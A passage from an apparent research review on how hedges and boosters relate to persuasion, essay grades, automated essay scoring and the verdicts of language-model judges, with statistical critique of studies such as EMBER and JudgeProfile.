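That doesn't prove that hedges had no effect. Cutting a comment removes its ending, where a writer may soften her conclusion, and the researchers warn that a feature can lose significance after such cuts without being a false positive. The share of words that are hedges can also mislead. Suppose a challenger hedges her main claim five times in 100 words and then adds 200 words of unhedged statistics. Her share of hedges falls by two thirds, although she sounds just as unsure of the claim. Hedges per claim would be a better measure, but a program would have to identify the claims first.

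### Debates before an audience and a committee

Formal debates partly avoid the length problem because both sides get similar speaking time. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) studied 118 Oxford-style debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained the most votes won.

The researchers wanted to separate the strength of a side's material from its style. Their program divided each debate into topics, such as the execution of innocent people in a debate on the death penalty, and inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side. It also counted features of style, including hedges from a list by Hyland. The researchers included hedges because they took them as a sign of weak arguments, citing the 2008 experiments by Britt, Durik and colleagues. Those experiments support a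 narrower claim, that some hedges in some positions make an argument less persuasive.

The model predicted the winner of 73.7% of debates, compared with 66.1% for a similar model that had the style features but no topic strengths. The accuracy is not a good measure of the effect of hedges, because the model used many other features. Hedges other than verbs were among its highest-weighted features for both strong and weak topics, and winners and losers did not differ significantly in how often they used these hedges. These results don't support the assumption that hedges mark weak arguments, but they aren't strong evidence against it either. The model inferred topic strength partly from the style features, and three people who judged the topics by hand agreed only loosely (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

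In a committee, hedged points may get more attention later. Tan and Lee (2016), in *Talk it up or play it down?*, used transcripts from 1977 to 2008 of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Within a single speech, they matched a word from a hedged sentence with one from an unhedged sentence that members had used equally often in the past. They then checked which of the two words other members used more afterwards. If hedging made no difference, the hedged word would win half the time, so they defined the effect as

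effect = share of pairs in which the hedged word recurs more − 0.5

This design holds the speaker and the moment constant. The researchers expected hedging to have a negative effect within a meeting and none in later ones. They found very little effect within a meeting, but words from hedged sentences were more likely to come up again in the following meetings. Superlatives such as "lowest" had a slightly negative effect.

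Members can repeat a word without agreeing with the person who used it. They also hedge when they discuss risks and forecasts, which the committee has to revisit anyway, so unresolved questions could produce this pattern even if the hedges had no influence.

### The same hedges under two scores

Quensel and colleagues used the same program to count hedges in IBM's short debate arguments and the ChangeMyView pairs. Their merged lexicon suited informal writing and included abbreviations such as "AFAIK" ("as far as I know").

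The program produced six measures for each argument: the number of hedges and their share of all words, each for the whole text, the first sentence and the last. The researchers then ran a separate regression for each measure. The IBM score is the share of 15 to 17 annotators who approved the argument, so they used a linear regression:

score = a + b × hedges + error

Here b is the change in the score for each extra hedge. A delta is a yes-or-no result, so for ChangeMyView they used a logistic regression, where p is the chance that the comment won:

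log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × hedges

Raising the constant e to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number by which one more hedge multiplies the odds of a delta. A ratio above 1 means the odds are higher with each added hedge.

| Hedge measure | IBM: change in score | ChangeMyView: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Count, whole text | −0.011* | 1.030* |
| Count, first sentence | −0.029* | 1.018 |
| Count, last sentence | 0.001 | 0.999 |
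| Share, whole text | −0.296* | 0.124* |
| Share, first sentence | −0.160* | 1.235 |
| Share, last sentence | −0.159* | 0.579 |

An asterisk marks results with p below 0.05. The figures for shares look large because they describe a change from a text with no hedges to one made up entirely of hedges. Realistic changes in hedging are much smaller.

On the IBM arguments, each extra hedge lowers the predicted score by about 0.011. With 16 annotators, one vote is worth 0.0625, so an argument would need nearly six more hedges to lose one vote. Measuring hedges as a share of words gives a similar estimate, since adding one hedge to a 25-word argument raises the share by about 0.04, which lowers the predicted score by 0.012.

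On ChangeMyView, whether hedging raises or lowers the odds of a delta depends on whether researchers count hedges or divide the count by length. One more hedge raises the odds by 3%, which would move an even chance to 50.7%, while one more hedge per 100 words lowers them by about 2%, which would move an even chance to 49.5%.

Hedges explain little of the variation in either score. The hedge count accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in IBM scores. For ChangeMyView, a comparable but not identical statistic is 1.1% for the count and 0.04% for the share. The count was still the best single predictor of a delta among the features tested, which also included emotions and storytelling. The largest models, which combined several features, reached about 4% for IBM and 1.4% for ChangeMyView. None included length as a separate feature.

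### Why the scores disagree

Quensel and colleagues conclude that hedges suggest poor rhetorical skill in formal debate but strengthen arguments in a forum. The claim about the forum rests on the raw count of hedges, and length can explain that result. The IBM arguments have at most 36 words, so counting their hedges is almost the same as measuring density. ChangeMyView comments vary much more in length. *ARGUS* (2026), which uses the same collection of discussions, reports an average of 99 words per comment but a median of 59, so a minority of long comments raises the average. Those long comments contain many hedges and win more often.

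When hedges are measured as a share of words, they have a negative coefficient in both collections. The ChangeMyView result is not enough to conclude that hedging hurts there. Its p-value was 0.018, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for six hedge measures, and Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in a similar test. Length alone could also produce a small negative coefficient if longer comments win more often and contain slightly fewer hedges per word, as the averages from Dambanemuya and colleagues suggest.

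Hedges may still affect the two scores differently because the raters have different roles. IBM's annotators were judging material for one side's speech, and IBM asked for impersonal arguments, so "I think" could lose points for breaking the instructions. On ChangeMyView, the judge is the person whose opinion is being challenged. She has asked for a discussion and may find "you might be overlooking something" easier to accept than "you are wrong".

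### What the regressions leave out

A regression can give the wrong answer about hedges if it leaves out something that goes along with hedging and also affects the score. For a linear regression without length, the problem has a simple formula:

measured effect of a hedge = true effect of a hedge + (effect of one extra word × extra words that come with each hedge)

The same reasoning holds approximately for a logistic regression. Suppose hedges have no effect, but each extra 50 words raises the odds of a delta by 3%, and each extra hedge comes with 50 more words on average. The regression would then give an odds ratio of about 1.03 for hedges, the same as the ChangeMyView result. The assumption of 50 extra words per hedge is realistic, since the matched challengers used roughly one hedge for every 54 words.

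Politeness causes a similar problem. A considerate challenger may hedge, read the post carefully and avoid insults, and any of these could earn her the delta. Quensel and colleagues print an example of a ChangeMyView reply that contains no hedges and won no delta, but it also calls the poster's thinking "very dumb". People who are certain may also hedge to be polite. Tan and Lee describe a Federal Reserve meeting in which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, assumed that a commodity index included iron ore and steel. An official named Kos corrected him with phrases such as "I don't think". Kos was right on every point, and Tan and Lee presume that he was sure of his facts. Concessions add more hedges of this kind.

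Topic matters less for ChangeMyView, because both replies in a pair answer the same post. The IBM arguments cover 11 topics, and the regression did not control for them. If people hedge more on a topic where good arguments are scarce, hedges will seem to lower the score even if annotators ignore them. The type of discussion may also matter. A 2017 study by Habernal and Gurevych, which Quensel and colleagues review, found more hedges in constructive, less polarised discussions.

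Skilled writers may hedge more but win for other reasons. Tan and colleagues found that people who had made more attempts on ChangeMyView won a larger share of them, but frequent challengers did not improve over time, so they may have been better persuaders from the start. In 2019, Luu, Tan and Smith linked hedging to debaters' improvement, but good debaters may learn to hedge while also learning to choose evidence and answer objections.

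The most serious omission is the strength of the evidence. If writers hedge more when their case is weak, hedged arguments will score lower even if readers respond only to the evidence. Controlling for length, topic and author would not remove this bias, because the same writer may hedge only the claims with weaker evidence.

### What a lexicon cannot see

Lists of hedge words also introduce errors. Tan and colleagues built theirs from studies of clinical documents and research articles, then applied it to Reddit. Lists count some words that express no doubt as hedges, and they miss hedges that use none of the usual words, such as Tan and Lee's example "I'm no Albert Einstein, but I say the answer is 1234". Random errors usually push the measured effect of hedges towards zero, but errors that cluster in certain arguments, such as those full of moral "should"s, can push it in either direction.

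Even a program that detected every hedge would not measure whether each one fits the evidence. In the IBM collection, every annotator approved an argument for banning gambling that begins with the claim that gambling "can be addictive". The program would count "can" as a hedge, and the word is appropriate because many people gamble without becoming addicted. But it would also count "can" in a sentence whose writer knew nothing about the subject.

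Hedging could appear to raise scores in one collection and lower them in another, even if both sets of readers react the same way to each kind of hedge. This can happen when the collections contain different shares of appropriate hedges and filler. Suppose each appropriate hedge raises an argument's score by 0.02 and each filler hedge lowers it by 0.03. The average hedge then lowers the score by 0.005 in a collection where half the hedges are appropriate, and raises it by 0.01 where 80% are.

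### An experiment on real arguments

Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of their findings are causal, and Dambanemuya and colleagues say only randomized experiments could support causal claims. An experimenter would have to randomly assign hedges to arguments to find out whether hedging changes their scores.

A researcher could start with several hundred replies to ChangeMyView-style posts, half with strong evidence and half with weak evidence. Writers would prepare four versions of each reply: one with neither hedges nor boosters, one with hedges that fit the evidence, one with filler hedges and one with boosters. All four would give the same reasons, with neutral words added to the first version to keep the lengths equal. Readers who hold the opposing view would each see one version at random, rate their confidence in their view from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and decide whether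 the reply deserved a delta. The ratings would show shifts too small to earn a delta.

A second group would judge the same texts using IBM's question, which asks whether they would recommend the argument for a friend's speech. If hedges raised one group's scores and lowered the other's, the difference would come from the readers and their task, not from the length or topics of the arguments. Comparing scores at the two levels of evidence would show whether either group was penalizing the hedge word itself.

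The experiment would need many readers, because the effects in the collections are small. If five extra hedges had the effect implied by the ChangeMyView count, they would raise the chance of a delta from 50% to about 53.7%. The experiment would need about 2,900 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

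## Hedges and boosters in graded essays and automated essay scoring

Unlike the posters on ChangeMyView and IBM's annotators, a teacher grading an essay also judges whether the student can write the way schools and universities expect. Academic writers hedge often, so hedging could earn marks even if it doesn't make the essay more persuasive.

### Stance in academic writing

Hyland treats hedges as one part of stance, which is how writers show their attitude and commitment to what they say. The other parts are boosters, attitude markers such as "surprisingly", and references to oneself such as "I" and "we". He argues that researchers need hedges to leave readers room to disagree and boosters to show where they are confident, because their readers are specialists who can reject a claim.

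Students learn this balance late. *Mastering Academic Language* (Uccelli, Dobbs and Scott, 2012) reviews research on adolescents' language development, which found that younger writers tend to make categorical judgments ("It is wrong to lie") and older ones write more about what might be true.

The change continues at university. Lancaster and Aull (2014), in *Linguistic Markers of Stance in Early and Advanced Academic Writing*, compared over 4,000 argumentative essays by new university students with the work of upper-level undergraduates and published academics. The more advanced writers hedged more and boosted less, and the new students differed most from the other groups. The study compared levels of experience, not grades, so it can't show that hedging improved students' marks.

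A rubric can reward caution without naming hedges, for example by giving points for precise claims or for answering objections. Some rubrics score hedges and boosters directly. Hidayati (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of AI and Human Evaluation of Hedges and Boosters*, used a ten-item rubric that includes "Balance Between Certainty and Caution". Another item gives five points for a wide variety of hedges and boosters and one point for a narrow range. That may teach students the wrong habit, since *Writing with attitude*, a comparison of dentistry reports, found that professionals used a narrower set of stance devices than students did.

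Hidayati had ChatGPT-4.5 and an experienced lecturer score texts by four Indonesian undergraduates. The two graders' overall scores did not differ significantly, but four texts are too few to show that they agree. Hidayati also told ChatGPT to find the hedges and boosters and then score the "accuracy of identification", so it seems to have been grading its own work.

### Do hedged essays get better grades?

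Uccelli and colleagues tested how hedges and boosters related to grades on 51 essays by final-year students at a high school in the northeastern United States. The students had 25 minutes to respond to the statement "We most resent in others the very flaws that we ourselves possess." Two experienced teachers gave each essay up to six points, and the researchers added the two scores. Other researchers, who did not know the grades, identified the hedges and boosters by hand.

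| Marker | Example | Essays with at least one | Average per essay | Correlation with grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "it might be true" | 21 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Booster | "it is absolutely true" | 16 | 0.35 | not significant |
| Marker of belief | "I believe" | 21 | 0.94 | not significant |
| Judgment or obligation | "people should not lie" | 18 | 0.69 | not significant |

Longer essays got better grades and contained more hedges, the same problem that undermined the raw counts from ChangeMyView. In this study, though, the number of hedges still predicted grades after the researchers accounted for length. Length explained 35% of the variation in grades, adding a measure of vocabulary and sentence complexity raised this to 40%, and adding the number of hedges raised it to 48%. For two essays equal on the other measures, each extra hedge went with a grade about half a point higher on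 the 12-point scale.

The result for boosters is only weak evidence that they make no difference, because no essay had more than two and, with 51 essays, a correlation below about 0.28 would not have been significant.

The result for hedges doesn't prove that the teachers were rewarding the words themselves. The students were told they could "support, refute, or qualify" a sweeping claim about human nature. A thoughtful student would probably have qualified it, and would have needed hedges to do so. The essay with the top grade says that a person "could use" resentment of other people's flaws to do some good. The researchers counted "could use" as a hedge, but the teachers may have been rewarding the idea.

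### How a program turns an essay into a grade

Developers of the older kind of automated scorer start with essays that people have already graded. They write a program that measures features of each essay, such as its length, range of vocabulary and number of spelling errors. A regression then finds the weight for each feature that best reproduces the human grades. To grade a new essay, the program measures the same features, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results and rounds the total to a grade:

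grade = a + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Uccelli and colleagues' regression has this form, although they used it to explain grades and not to assign them:

grade = 0.63 + 0.07 × clauses + 0.03 × complexity + 0.52 × hedges

If a school used this formula to grade essays, a student who added two hedges would gain about one point, as much as she would gain by writing 15 more clauses. She would gain that point even if the teachers whose grades produced the formula had cared only about good thinking, and hedges simply tended to appear in essays that showed it.

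A hedge can also raise an essay's score when the scoring program does not measure hedging. Changing "People resent their own flaws" to "It is possible that people resent their own flaws" adds four words and a clause, which will raise the score in a program that rewards length. A hedge such as "presumably" might also raise the vocabulary score.

The testing organisation ETS found that its automated scorer, e-rater, scored AI-written essays higher than human raters did. The AI essays did very well on language features even when their ideas were limited. Hedges probably don't explain the higher scores, because *Rhetorical distinctions*, a comparison of essays by ChatGPT and by students, found significantly fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays.

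To build some newer scorers, developers take a language model such as BERT, which converts an essay's words into numbers, and train it further to predict human grades. They don't have to build features by hand or decide in advance that "perhaps" matters. If graders gave cautious essays higher marks, the model can learn that pattern, and it may also learn where hedges tend to appear in good essays. Developers can't read a hedge's effect from a list of weights, so they have to change the wording and see how the model's grade changes.

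In the newest approach, a general-purpose language model that hasn't been trained on graded essays is given the question, the essay, a rubric and instructions, and generates a grade. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two models this way on answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in informal English, with grammatical errors and with non-native phrasing, while trying to keep the content the same. They instructed the models not to penalize style.

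LLaMA 3.3 70B still took 1.90 points out of 10 off informal essays, and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20, while most changes of style in mathematics and programming made little difference. A model can check whether "x = 4" is correct, but it can't check an essay about a social issue in the same way. In earlier experiments, people listening to advisers also relied more on confidence when they couldn't find out who was right. Jadhav and colleagues did not test hedges, and some of the loss may be fair, because casual wording can make an argument less precise.

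Some scorers based on language models are less sensitive to style. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined one designed to score short written answers to a situational judgment test, which asks people how they would handle a described situation. Meaningless padding, spelling errors and the sophistication of the writing generally had little effect on its scores.

### Adding hedges and grading again

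The most direct way to test whether a scorer rewards hedges is to change the hedges in an essay and grade it again. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) proposes diagnosing essay scorers with controlled edits of this general kind. But no study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have changed only the hedges or boosters in student essays and measured the effect on an automated grade.

The closest test, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), used 504 research papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that accepted half of them. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each paper without changing its claims, numbers or evidence. Six language models then reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10.

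All six models favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so most strongly, rating the confident version higher for 40% of papers and lower for 6%, with an average rating of 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the others. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so least, rating the confident version higher for 36% of papers and lower for 27%. All six also gave the confident versions better marks for evidence, although both versions of each paper had the same experiments.

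To separate the effects of hedges and boosters, Macharla Vasu and colleagues edited the rewritten papers again and had three of the models review the new versions. The table shows how often each edit raised or lowered a paper's rating.

| Edit | GPT-5.5: raised / lowered | Claude Sonnet 4.6: raised / lowered | Gemini 3.5 Flash: raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
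| Remove boosters from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Add boosters to the cautious version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered ratings with all three models. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to cautious papers lowered their ratings, possibly because a paper full of both "may" and "clearly" sounds inconsistent.

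The confident versions did not reliably outscore the original papers either. They scored significantly higher with two models, significantly lower with two and about the same with the other two. The cautious versions, which added many hedges, scored lower than the originals with all six.

Part of that loss may be deserved, because the cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and nothing in the evidence called for the extra ones. Some of the extra hedges qualified data, and Britt and colleagues argued that hedging data can put off human readers too. In a sample rewrite of a passage from the researchers' own paper, an effect "appears to occur" in one model, and the exact percentages follow. Another rewrite changes "evaluate" to "attempt to assess", which weakens the claim about what the researchers did. The experiment shows a penalty for unnecessary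 hedges but provides little evidence about appropriate ones.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found a similar preference when language models scored job interview answers. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Neither study shows how hedging would affect essay scores, because an essay grader may want to see that a student can qualify a claim, while an interviewer wants to know whether a candidate is competent.

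Researchers could test this with the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus, which contains about 25,000 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, each with a human grade on a six-point scale. Editors would prepare versions of each sampled essay like those proposed for the ChangeMyView replies (no hedges, fitting hedges, filler hedges and boosters), plus one with only neutral words added.

A feature-based program, a trained language model and a prompted language model would each grade every version. If neutral words raised the grade as much as hedges did, the scorer would be rewarding length. If the two kinds of hedge had the same effect, the scorer would be responding to the words regardless of whether they fit. Teachers would grade the same texts, each seeing only one version of an essay, so that researchers could tell whether a program's preference came from human grading or arose separately.

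The sample could be fairly small because the same scorer can grade every version of an essay. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 review the same papers repeatedly, the ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If essay grades on a 10-point scale varied as much and the edit affected every essay equally, about 400 essays would give an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1 points.

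### Why teachers and online readers may differ

Teachers and online readers may want different amounts of hedging partly because they see different amounts. The high-school essays averaged 0.86 hedges in about 230 words, or 3.7 per thousand words. The ChangeMyView challengers used about 18 per thousand. The counts aren't directly comparable, because Uccelli and colleagues marked hedges by hand and put "I believe" in a separate category. Still, a hedge probably stands out more in an essay that would otherwise have none than in a reply that already has seven. Uccelli and colleagues suggest that too many hedges could weaken an essay, but they saw no such essays in their sample.

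A tactful hedge may make it easier for a poster on ChangeMyView to change their mind, but a teacher can give an essay on resentment full marks without being persuaded by it. She is checking for the skills the assignment is meant to teach, including recognising that a general claim has exceptions.

Hsin and Snow (2020) had adolescents read argumentative essays and choose which purposes each one suited, such as convincing someone. Hedges may be part of why an essay suits one purpose better than another. A student writing from memory in 25 minutes has little evidence for a claim about all people, so caution usually fits what she knows. Someone challenging a view on Reddit has time to find a source, so a reader may reasonably ask why he wrote "probably" instead of looking it up.

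## How language-model judges respond to expressed certainty

The language models that reviewed research papers for Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave hedged versions lower ratings, but nobody could say what rating each version deserved. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. If a judge checking whether answers are correct accepts "The first prime number after 50 is 53" but rejects the same sentence with "I'm not sure, but" in front, the rejection is a mistake.

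### How researchers ask for a verdict

Researchers and developers use language-model judges in several ways, and a hedge gives the judge different information in each:

- **One text with a reference answer.** The judge sees the question, the right answer and the text to grade, and decides whether the text matches. A hedge tells it nothing about the truth that it doesn't already have.
- **One text without a reference answer.** The judge has only what it learned in training. If it doesn't know the answer, a hedge is a clue that the text may be wrong.
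- **Two texts.** The judge picks the better one, usually without a reference. A hedge can tip the choice when the texts are otherwise about equally good.

To test how a judge reacts to wording, researchers start with a text they know is right or wrong. They make a copy that differs only by an added hedge or booster, then ask the judge for a verdict on each version. If the verdicts differ, the cause is either the added words or chance.

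### The EMBER benchmark

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a benchmark called EMBER and used it to test five models from 2023 and 2024 as judges. Its larger part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot and already marked right or wrong by people. GPT-4o produced a hedged and a boosted copy of every answer, and the researchers corrected the roughly 2% that read unnaturally. The judges saw the reference answer and could reply only "Yes" or "No".

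The table shows how the judges did on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Boosted | Hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
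| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |

All five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of plainly stated correct answers and 73.7% of hedged correct answers, although it was given the reference answer each time. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, so hedging made it stricter with both. Because most of the answers were correct, its overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers still fell from about 91% to 76%.

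Every judge also accepted slightly fewer boosted answers than plain ones. A listener who follows the confidence heuristic would accept more of them, so these judges did not simply reward confidence. Some of the drop may come from clumsy phrasing, since chatbots often use boosters such as "My certainty level for this answer is high", which few people would add to a plain fact.

The row for GPT-4-turbo differs from the one in Lee and colleagues' main table. They describe this model as an exception that tended to accept answers with markers. However, combining their separate results for the benchmark's two question sets gives the same figures with the columns for right and wrong answers swapped, so the exception is probably a mistake in the table. With the columns corrected, GPT-4-turbo marks down hedged right answers as the other judges do, though only by about three points.

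Lee and colleagues also conclude that more capable judges are less sensitive to markers. That fits the comparison between the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged correct answers, while the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo lost about five. The loss also depended on which system wrote the answers, and GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on New Bing's correct answers.

### Counting changed verdicts

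Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. If a judge switches ten verdicts from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same. Lee and colleagues therefore also report a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's verdict on the plain version:

verdict switch rate = share that went from right to wrong + share that went from wrong to right

When GPT-4o judged hedged versions of GPT-4's correct answers, 19.4% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 0.4% changed from wrong to right. In total, 19.8% of verdicts switched, and accuracy fell by 19 points.

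Some verdicts would have changed without any hedge, because a judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, measured this in nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by repeating the same question, adding a meaningless string of characters to the judge's instructions, and swapping the order of opposing arguments. On average, these changes altered between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers had picked items judges were likely to be uncertain about, so the rate for easy factual questions may be lower.

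A switch rate of 3% or 4% in EMBER could therefore be chance alone, and the direction of the changes helps show whether it is. If a marker has no effect, the two verdicts are like two draws from the same distribution, so about as many should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. GPT-4o's verdicts on boosted copies of New Bing's right answers fit this pattern, with 1.7% changing each way. The split of 19.4% to 0.4% for hedged answers is far from even.

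### Were the hedges only hedges?

Lee and colleagues took their hedges from earlier research on the phrases chatbots use most, and they used each about as often as chatbots do. The most common was "I'm not sure", at 12%. Others were "I cannot say for certain" and "It is possible". Neither "probably" nor "likely" was among the 20 phrases, so EMBER mostly tests strong expressions of doubt and provides little evidence about mild ones.

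A few of the phrases do more than hedge. "Seems unlikely" suggests that the answer is false, "I don't know" retracts it, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" sounds like a refusal to give one. One item in the benchmark uses this last phrase and then names an actor's character anyway. A judge has some reason to reject text that contradicts itself. These three phrases make up about 21% of the hedges, so they could account for all of GPT-4o's loss on GPT-4's right answers, but not all of Llama-3-8B's 47-point loss. The results combine all 20 phrases, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

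The researchers also assigned hedges without regard to whether the answers were right, so in EMBER a hedge is no guide to accuracy.

### People given the same task

Lee and colleagues had nine people judge 100 of the same answers. Three saw the plain versions, three the boosted ones and three the hedged ones, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

Each version received only 300 verdicts, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of about five points. A drop as large as GPT-4o's, whose accuracy across all 2,000 answers fell by about ten points with hedges, would probably have shown up. Human judges agreed with one another somewhat less on hedged answers than on plain ones (0.68 against 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), which may mean that the hedges confused some of them.

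The human raters had the correct answer beside the text and were told to check whether the two matched. The result shows that people can ignore a hedge when it is irrelevant to their task. It does not cover raters who lack the answer, such as those whose choices train reward models. Sah and colleagues' participants relied on confidence when they could not check the advice.

### Choosing between two answers

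The other part of EMBER has 823 instructions, such as converting five seconds to milliseconds, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each answer could be plain, hedged or boosted, which gives nine combinations. Because judges often favour a text for its position, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer when at most one of the two had a marker.

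| Judge | Both plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer boosted | Wrong answer hedged | Wrong answer boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 94.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 96.2% | 95.1% |

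The judges again favoured plain answers over boosted ones and boosted ones over hedged ones. When the right answer was hedged, Llama-3-8B picked it less than half the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only five points, far less than in its worst case on the factual questions. When both answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its choices, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so the hedges did not push its choices in any clear direction.

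The instructions to the judge, which were to choose the "best" output and then the correct one, may have contributed to the penalty. A judge could reasonably prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one on a simple arithmetic question, but not when the confident answer is wrong.

Without a reference answer, a habit of distrusting hedges can pay off if writers hedge mostly when they are wrong. We can estimate from the table how often they would have to. A hedge on the wrong answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.9 points, and one on the right answer lowered it by 5.0 points. If only one answer in each pair has a hedge, and it falls on the wrong answer a share p of the time, the judge breaks even when

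2.9 × p = 5.0 × (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 63%. For the other four judges, p is between 60% and 77%. A judge would therefore gain accuracy from the hedges of a writer who usually knows when she is wrong, and would lose accuracy if the writer hedged out of politeness or habit.

### What the penalty does to a comparison of models

Developers often compare two models by counting how often a judge prefers each one's answers. Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, using Llama-3-70B as the judge. Unlike in the benchmark, both answers could be right, or neither. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons with plain answers, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers only.

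The drop is more than twice the same judge's 16.5-point drop on the benchmark pairs. One likely reason is that two models often give equally good answers, which leaves the judge little else to base its choice on. Answers are also usually this close when developers compare strong models.

A chatbot that hedges every answer is unrealistic, but the lead would disappear long before that. If GPT-4o's hedged answers fared as they did in this test and its other answers kept winning 58.6% of the time, its total would fall to 50% once it hedged about 24% of its answers:

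(58.6 − 50) / (58.6 − 22.8) = 0.24

The calculation assumes the hedged answers are otherwise typical. Hedging would hurt a model less if it hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, because it would have lost many of those comparisons anyway.

### Can instructions fix it?

Lee and colleagues tried two changes to the judge's instructions, both with Llama-3-70B. One warned that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving". The other asked the judge to reason step by step before judging. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge lost when the right answer was hedged.

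| Instructions | Choosing between two answers | Checking GPT-4's answer against a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| With the warning | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 7.7 | 13.6 |

The paper says both changes made the judge more robust, but its figures support this only when the judge chooses between two answers. Reasoning halved the penalty in that task but more than quadrupled it when the judge had a reference. A judge that reasons about an answer containing "I cannot say for certain" may conclude that the writer never committed to the answer. The warning is also ambiguous, because a judge could take it as a reason to ignore the markers or to distrust the text.

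A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Grade the claim and ignore any words about how sure the writer is". That would suit a factual check, but it would be bad for grading arguments, where the judge should also assess whether the claim goes beyond the evidence.

### Noticing a hedge and caring about it

A judge could mark down hedged texts because it pays too much attention to hedges or because it gives them too much weight once it has detected them. EMBER measures only the combined effect. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two in a study of 21 open language-model judges, ranging from very small to very large. They included versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Kimi, but none from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

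The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, mostly conversations with chatbots, summaries and test questions. Each judge chose the better response in every pair. It also identified which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including hedging, confidence, clarity and correctness. The judge made each attribute comparison twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and the researchers kept the comparison only if the two answers agreed.

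They then used a logistic regression to predict each judge's overall choices from its own comparisons:

chance of choosing response A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each weight w measures how strongly the attribute predicts the judge's choice, and b is a constant. To compare judges, Cao and colleagues scaled the weights so that their average size was 1 for each judge.

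When two judges chose different winners, they still gave the same answer on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes the two smallest models, which tended to pick whichever response came second. The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute.

Cao and colleagues found that judges agreed on attributes more often than on winners, but only when inconsistent answers were discarded. With just one answer per comparison, the rates were nearly the same (76.5% for attributes and 76.7% for winners).

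The table covers the attributes closest to expressed certainty. It includes all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Size of weight (average is 1) | Agreement when two judges chose the same winner | Agreement when they chose different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.94 | 87.9% | 62.4% |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 1.04 | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| Qualification | 0.64 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
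| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Uncertainty expression | 0.56 | 89.0% | 88.9% |

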